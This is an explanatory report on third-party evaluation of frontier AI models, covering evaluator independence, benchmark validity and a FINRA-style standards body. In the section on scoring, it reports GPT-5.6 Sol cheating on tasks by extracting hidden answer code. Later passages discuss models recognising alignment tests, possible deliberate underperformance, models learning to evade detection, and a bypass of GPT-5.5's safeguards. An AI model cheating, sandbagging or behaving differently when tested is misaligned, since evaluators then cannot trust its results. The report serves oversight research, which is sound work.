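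METR's assessment has a different limitation, which is its narrow scope. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and said that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment is narrower. METR may therefore learn a great deal about one training run without learning whether the others are safe, which creates a risk of the abstraction error that *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about.

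Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz welcomed the four projects and thought the partners credible, but noted that none of the projects would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such checks were one of the main purposes of Amodei's proposal, which Altman said he would match. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

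OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors may ask to speak to additional employees, and that there is a process for getting statements from the company about things they have learned informally. If Apollo started at once, its four months will run until about March 2027, so it is too early in December 2026 to know what the assessors will find or how much OpenAI will redact. Whatever the reports contain, OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, because the agreed terms fall short of it.

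### The evaluator's secrets

The negotiations have mostly been about protecting companies from evaluators, but evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, either deliberately or because they end up in its training data. The model's score then rises whether or not it has become safer or more capable. If the model runs on the developer's computers, an evaluator may reveal the questions just by running the test.

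*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a machine learning position paper, describes privacy as a concern for both sides, since the developer does not want to hand over its model and the evaluator does not want to hand over its test. The paper explores cryptography and specialised hardware as possible solutions. In principle, the test could be run on the model inside a protected computer that neither side can inspect and that releases only the results. The developer would keep its weights private, and the evaluator could reuse its questions.

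Evaluators embedded in a company are well placed to read its records and question its staff, but it is harder for them to keep their test questions secret from the company. METR's team at Anthropic works on laptops that Anthropic issued, and the testers at OpenAI could not take their laptops out of the building. A developer could reasonably use both kinds of evaluator, giving embedded ones free access to its records while others test the finished model from outside with questions the developer never sees.

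## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it evaluates?

Fully independent evaluators of frontier AI are hard to find. METR takes no money from developers, but it sees their confidential information only with their permission. Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, is paid by Anthropic and also runs a business with it. An experiment with factories in India suggests that auditors report much more truthfully when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. However, that reform relied on a government regulator and a good supply of auditors.

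### Bias without dishonesty

An evaluator can depend on a developer because the developer pays it, chooses it or does other business with it, or because the two have personal or ideological ties. Any of these can bias even an honest evaluator, because evaluations involve many decisions that could reasonably go either way. In the invented biology standard, for example, a pass could depend on how many of the model's disputed answers were harmless, and honest evaluators might disagree on the number.

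An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it evaluates, as UL Solutions does, has a reason to be lenient. It may also stop looking for problems sooner after a reassuring result than after an alarming one. Credit ratings provide some evidence of leniency. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

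A developer's choice of evaluator can affect the result even if the developer pays nothing. If one of five honest evaluators believes that a chatbot could never help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer can get a sincere, reassuring report by picking that one. An evaluator's worry about being invited back can also matter, as it did in the Hugging Face inquiry. According to Reuters, experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

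An evaluator's other business can compromise its independence even if it doesn't charge for the evaluation. A consulting firm that helps customers use a developer's model could lose sales if its evaluators called the model unsafe. The evaluators would know this, and it could influence their findings even if managers never interfered.

Personal ties, such as friendships, past jobs and hopes of future ones, can make an evaluator too lenient, or too harsh if they left the company after a quarrel. Shared beliefs are harder to notice, and evaluators who share the developer's assumptions may not think to test them. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, appeals to honesty won't achieve much, and it is important to know whether different incentives would.

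### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring yearly audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The court had tried to prevent abuse. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

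The researchers took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system, while the other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
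- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. In the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's work under each system, so it did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

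Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), but most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random could still pocket the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant, if nobody re-checked the work. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

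### How far the trial applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. But Gujarat already had certificates and rotation, so the trial is a good reason not to rely on those alone. It also suggests that the auditors' character was not the main problem. When a developer picks and pays its evaluator, the evaluator is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system, though it may have more of a public reputation to lose.

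The re-checks would be harder to copy. An engineer could return to the same pipe and measure the same chemical. A second evaluator could likewise repeat an AI test with fixed scoring, or check whether a company had kept a safeguard switched on. But nobody can directly measure whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If two teams disagree about that, there may be no way to tell which was more accurate and should get the bonus. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with the second team might only teach them to guess what it will say.

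Frontier AI also has far fewer companies. Suppose it had five developers and three qualified evaluators. If a lottery assigned one evaluator to each developer every year, an evaluator would get the same developer about once every three years. The developer could no longer reward leniency with more contracts, but it could still be slow to give documents to an evaluator that had been harsh last time, or offer jobs to the staff of one that had been lenient. If one of the three evaluators had a conflict of interest, only two would be left.

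Gujarat's plants faced a regulator that could punish them, while a developer in a voluntary scheme can leave. The central fund used money raised for the study, so the trial did not show whether companies would keep paying into a fund that supports auditors they dislike. It also did not test ways to handle friendships between auditors and staff at the companies they audit.

### METR and its critics

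METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much money from many donors, it should be able to survive losing one of them.

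METR accepts a lot of free use of models from the companies it evaluates. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is worth millions of dollars and so compromises METR's independence. METR can't pay salaries with free model use, but it would have to pay for that use itself if the companies stopped providing it for free.

Indirect funding is also disputed. SE Gyges writes that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, which then gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

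The writer Kevin Bass made a similar accusation in a post that drew nearly five million views. He claims that Anthropic shares owned by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund METR through Coefficient Giving and a related foundation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claim but had not verified it. Forbes put the donated shares at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion in May. Moskovitz says the shares are all in his foundation and that he does not benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

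Even if the money did follow this route, it would bias METR only if METR expected to lose funding for lowering Anthropic's value, and tracing the money doesn't establish that METR expects this.

The personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR began as part of ARC, which Open Philanthropy funded, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Karnofsky, an early adviser to METR, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In a disclosure that SE Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges adds that several prominent METR employees previously held prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit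 would normally have a conflict of interest.

Some critics object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about AI catastrophes. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, calls the movement cultish and repeats a New York Post report that Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, was once Dario Amodei's housemate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

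These beliefs could bias METR for or against Anthropic. Its staff might be lenient if they think a careful company should stay at the frontier. They might also exaggerate the dangers of AI, which would hurt Anthropic.

METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and discloses the remaining ones in its reports. This answers the charge about money better than the one about friendships, because readers who know about a friendship still can't tell how much it affected the findings. METR can also point to its record, such as its criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research, but occasional criticism doesn't rule out bias. The researchers in Gujarat could measure the bias because someone else took the same readings, but no second team is known to have repeated METR's confidential work with the same access.

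In its report on AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

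METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But a report can be entirely true and still be more favourable to a company because the evaluator needs to be invited back. Refusing payment doesn't solve this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment in September, yet Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The terms METR obtained in October are better, but Anthropic can still decline to renew them.

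### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Accenture's ties to Anthropic are commercial. When Anthropic announced their partnership on 18 September, it said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was urgent, though it thought long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reports. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. The two already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide.

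Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, it says that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI and so understands how they use it. That knowledge is probably useful, since an evaluator should know what customers do with a model. But if Faculty's staff found that Claude was too dangerous for some of those customers, Accenture might lose work as well as Anthropic. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic but give it more clients in the industry to please.

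Researchers published the evaluators' open letter on the day Anthropic announced the deal. The signatories wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. They also wrote that an evaluator should refuse any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

METR seems to meet all three conditions, though some critics might count free use of models as a reward. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, unless its joint group with Anthropic is too small to matter.

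The condition on payment allows a developer to pay its evaluator directly, as long as the fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds. But if the developer decides each year whether to renew the contract, the next fee may depend on the last report. The three conditions also let the developer choose its evaluator, and they don't cover friendships.

### What the remedies would cost

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It cites the collapse of Enron, in which thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions, as a warning about auditors who depend on their clients for money. Donations have helped pay for AI evaluations so far, but the article describes them as too unpredictable and small to support a whole field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University,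 likewise says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

If AI companies paid into a common fund, an evaluator would no longer rely on payment from the company it was judging. However, somebody would have to run the fund, and if one of four equal contributors threatened to leave after a harsh report, all the evaluators would have to worry about their budgets. A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving but would need a law.

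If an outside body assigned evaluators, developers could not choose their own. The body would need enough expertise to avoid sending a hacking specialist to judge a biology test. Developers would also have to show trade secrets to people they had not chosen, so they might reasonably ask for the right to reject an evaluator, such as one that also worked for a competitor. But if there were only three candidates, a company that could reject two of them would in effect choose the third.

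A ban on other business would be simpler. Duflo and colleagues note that American law already restricts what other services financial auditors and credit rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess. In AI, a ban could exclude large consulting firms, which have the money and staff to expand quickly but often sell AI services too.

Rotation gives an evaluator less time to become friendly with a company, and a new team may notice what the old one missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, since a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation would therefore probably work better if someone other than the company picked the replacement. An embedded evaluator at an AI company may also need months to learn where the company keeps its evidence and whom to ask about it. Each replacement would have to learn this again, and one more organisation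 would know the company's secrets.

Accreditation would let an outside authority exclude evaluators that were incompetent or too close to developers, much as OSHA does with testing laboratories. Gujarat's certificates achieved little because the regulator hardly checked the auditors' work. An AI accreditor would therefore need to repeat some evaluations, which would take staff, money and access to confidential systems. If it set strict requirements too early, it might also protect established evaluators from new competitors.

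All these remedies depend on a small supply of qualified people. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. SE Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that METR could even keep a record of what the company does. Elizabeth Barnes has explained that METR has to compete with developers for staff. A rule excluding everyone with recent ties to a developer would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

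Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times. Strict independence rules could at first concentrate oversight in this way, by disqualifying some of the few existing evaluators. The Fortune commentary predicts that a legal requirement for outside checks would attract engineers, security researchers and auditors to the field, but training them would take time.

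In the meantime, companies could copy the re-checks from Gujarat on a small scale. For example, METR might repeat a random sample of Faculty's tests at Anthropic, and Faculty some of METR's. Neither evaluator is fully independent, but METR's ties are mainly personal and Accenture's are commercial, so the two evaluators are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. Anthropic would have to give Faculty more access than Faculty had in October, and both evaluators would have to agree to publish their disagreements.

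## Are the tests good enough to base a standard on?

Most tests of frontier models are not yet good enough to decide whether a model meets a standard by its score alone. Recent results have depended on how evaluators scored cheating, how many of the questions were faulty and how much computation the model could use. But a standard could already specify how evaluators should run a test and what they should disclose about it.

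Even two fully independent evaluators can check each other's work only if their test is sound. A test used for a pass-or-fail rule has to meet four requirements. It has to measure the ability or behaviour that the rule is about, and it should give the same result when someone repeats it on the same model. Neither the developer nor the model should be able to cheat on it. It should also still distinguish between models a year later, when they are all more capable. UL's rule that a pressure cooker must withstand five times its maximum design pressure does well on all four, partly because a cooker can't detect that it is being tested and nobody expects cookers to become much stronger within a year.

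### Measuring the right thing

A *benchmark* is a fixed group of tasks with a standard scoring method. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using a popular programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, because models had increasingly been trained on its tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The company withdrew that recommendation in July after an audit.

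SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. The model reads a description of a feature and writes the code, which must pass hidden tests without breaking anything that worked before. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions, and they found 200 broken tasks. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

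Some tests rejected working code over a detail that was not in the description. Some descriptions left out a requirement or misled the model. These faults make a model look weaker than it is, but other tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

Frontier models had nevertheless reached a score of 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70 per cent, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests may explain some of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories. A standard that had set a limit of, say, 75 per cent in the spring would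 have had no clear meaning by the summer.

A standards body could check a benchmark for such faults before adopting it. It would be harder to show that the sound tasks have much to do with the danger. The best-known measure of what models can do on their own is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a four-hour task.

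METR acknowledges that its original tasks differ from real work. For example, Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that every task has to be automatically scorable, none involves other agents, and few require care with limited resources. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. The comparison is rough because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and METR timed generally skilled programmers, while a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

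OpenAI's own results suggest more capable AI, but they vary widely by task. In *Research acceleration*, a November update, the company estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 35 per cent at launching them. METR added more open-ended tasks the same month. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A rule about automated research that relied on a coding benchmark could therefore impose heavy safeguards on a model that still can't choose a worthwhile experiment.

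### Getting the same answer twice

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating attempts differently.

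The last column applies an invented standard to METR's figures. Under this standard, a developer may not release a model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more until a third party has approved its safeguards.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Free to release |
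| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Needs approval |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Needs approval |

Each method can be defended. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so METR normally counts the attempt as a failure. But the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. For someone worried about hacking, stealing the answer may also be a sign of a dangerous skill. Leaving the attempts out avoids these assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

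A standards committee should choose one method in advance, but that would not have settled this case, because even under METR's usual method the interval runs from well below the limit to well above it.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both conclusions may well be right, but they are expert judgements, so rerunning the test would not settle a disagreement.

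Cheating had also inflated METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR removed the successes obtained by cheating, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Scores can change even without cheating. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, though the models were the same.

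Test results also depend on how much the evaluator can spend. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did up to 59 per cent better in simulated hacking exercises when it let them use 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million. According to OpenAI's playbook, performance was still improving at 100 million. An evaluator with little money may therefore clear a model that a well-funded attacker could use to do much more than the tests showed.

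Time horizons can also be a misleading unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A standard that set its warning level at a tenth of the dangerous level would give much less warning at short horizons than at long ones.

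Measurements against Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one are similarly uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate in November was right at the threshold, but the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure from the company's index was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The result also depends on the comparison period, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. In August Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought in November that Anthropic apparently had.

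### Tests that the model recognises

A developer can game a test by training its model on the questions, so evaluators try to keep them secret. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (NIST, 2026). Secrecy does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use.

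Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones. Two of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

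Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results do not show how often models recognise a test unprompted, or whether this affects their behaviour. Other evidence suggests that models do recognise tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to which the model's explicit remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite experiments in which weakening or strengthening a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour.

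Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's playbook, had a more mixed result. Apollo indicated to the model that high scores might block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52 per cent of these cases its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control cases. Apollo found little sign of deliberate underperformance, though a model that recognises the test might answer honestly because that is what the testers are looking for.

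This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can hide an ability only by failing the test, and evaluators can respond with better tools, more attempts or further training. A good result on a behaviour test may mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary pre-release tests could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Tests of behaviour may therefore need an evaluator embedded at the developer.

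### Tests that wear out

Frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The test was difficult at first but is now nearly useless, because so many of its tasks are faulty that a further rise might reflect the faults more than the models' abilities. Eight months is a short time to revise a standard. UL's technical committees take one to two months just to vote on a drafted change.

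METR's tasks also soon became too easy. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, so that it can find the point in between. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, weeks after METR had updated its tasks, solved some of the hardest ones. METR put its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR researcher David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

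A rule can still work when its test is outdated. If obligations begin when novices using a model answer half of a set of biology questions, and every new model now gets them to 95 per cent, the rule correctly applies to all of them. But a test that is too easy can't help a developer show that its model is still below some higher threshold. Anthropic faced this problem with automated research in its August risk report. A standard could treat any model that comes close to full marks as over the threshold. This would be safe but might burden harmless models until someone wrote a harder test, though developers would at least have a reason to pay for one.

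### What a standard could require now

In 2023 Karnofsky doubted that the field was ready for standards that told companies exactly what to do, and he still seems to be right about pass marks. But a standard can set rules for how evaluators work and what they disclose before it sets pass marks.

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is a fairly detailed proposal for disclosure. Evaluators should first state whether they are trying to show that a model can do something, that it is better or worse than another model, or that its safeguards withstand attack. This affects the choice of *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. An evaluator comparing two models should test them under the same conditions, while one measuring the most a model can do should use the best setup that a capable user could reasonably put together.

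The report should then describe the tasks, the exact system tested, including any safeguards, and the methods used to draw out its abilities. It should give the budget in attempts, tokens, time and money. It should explain how the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how any cases found affected the result. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does much of this. If it had reported only the result of its usual method, readers would have seen a horizon of 11.3 hours and not known that another defensible method gave 71 hours.

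OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders evaluate it, and its proposal lets evaluators leave out details for security or confidentiality. OpenAI also says the playbook does not try to settle how to test for misalignment. Still, most of the items would be as useful to a critic of OpenAI as to the company. OpenAI has since helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

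Governments have published guidance too, all of it voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, issued a draft on automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST has also proposed statistical methods that often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely, and demonstrated them on 22 frontier models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations.

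The American and British governments also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members published joint guidance in July. *Best Practice* (2026) builds on CAISI's draft and on the UK AI Security Institute's guidance about drawing out a model's abilities. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to keep complete logs. Evaluators should refine their instructions to the model on one set of questions and report results only from another, because tuning the instructions to the test questions may inflate the score. If a model's output includes a remark that the model is being tested, they should report this with the result.

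The network's guidance leaves out much of what a frontier safety standard would need, including attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and experiments on how much a model helps people. The invented biology rule depends on an experiment with novices and a test of safeguards, and the guidance covers neither.

A standards body could nevertheless write these requirements now:

- Before testing, the evaluator records what it will measure, how it will score cheating and which result would trigger an obligation.
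- The report covers the items in OpenAI's playbook, and gives the result under each reasonable scoring method.
- The evaluator keeps full logs, and a second evaluator rescores a random sample.
- Every result comes with a confidence interval, and the obligations apply if the interval reaches the threshold.
- Each test has an expiry date, after which a developer can't use it to show that a model is safe.

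The rule about intervals would matter most. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed approval under the 24-hour limit even by METR's usual method, because its interval reaches 40 hours. Some harmless models would also need approval, but this would give developers a reason to want more precise tests. They would benefit from imprecise tests if the evaluator instead had to prove that a model was over the limit.

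A standards body could not yet defend a rule that a model is safe to release if its time horizon is below a certain number of hours, or if it behaves well in a certain share of alignment tests. A defensible pass mark for safeguards is a little closer, provided it specifies the attacker's skill and effort. Counting blocked requests is not enough, because a filter could stop 994 of 1,000 ordinary requests and still fail completely against someone who has found a way around it. According to the playbook, the UK AI Security Institute's experts found a single way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the harmful hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

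A developer could follow every rule about process and still release a dangerous model. A standard could reduce this risk by using an imperfect test score to decide which models need closer examination, such as a higher level of audit. If a model were flagged by mistake, the developer would lose some time and money, and experts would still have to decide whether the model was safe to release.

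## What would a standards body modelled on Wall Street's self-regulator do?

A self-regulator for AI modelled on the one for American brokers would write rules for frontier developers, check whether they comply and punish those that don't, all under a government agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something close to this in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a standards body since then. According to the only detailed report, it would have no government supervision. By early December there was no sign that it had launched.

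### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates the firms and people who buy and sell shares, bonds and other securities for American customers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, watches daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Its members fund it through fees. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members, often under a government regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

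With few exceptions, federal law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA must file proposed rules with the SEC, which invites public comment and has to approve the important ones. Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Suppose a brokerage's salespeople trade constantly in the accounts of retired customers to earn commissions. FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's records and question its staff, and FINRA can punish a refusal even if it never proves any other violation. If the examiners find improper trading, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel may fine the firm, bar the salespeople from the industry or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal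 court.

Any trade association can charge fees, write rules and inspect members who agree to it. FINRA has more power over its members because a broker can't leave it and stay in business. If membership were voluntary, a brokerage facing a $2 million fine could resign and keep its customers. A federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that FINRA can't sue to collect its fines, so it relies on the threat of expelling firms that don't pay.

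FINRA's strength also comes from the government behind it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that FINRA functions only because it rests on nearly a century of federal securities law and because the SEC oversees its work. FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as its own rules. They add that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, an appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA's harshest penalty therefore depends both on the law that makes expulsion ruinous and on the SEC's ability to review it. Some critics doubt that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this support.

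### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wanted the United States to create a standards body that the federal government would oversee and industry would mostly pay for. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify. He thought the body would need a substantial budget to pay for world-class experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

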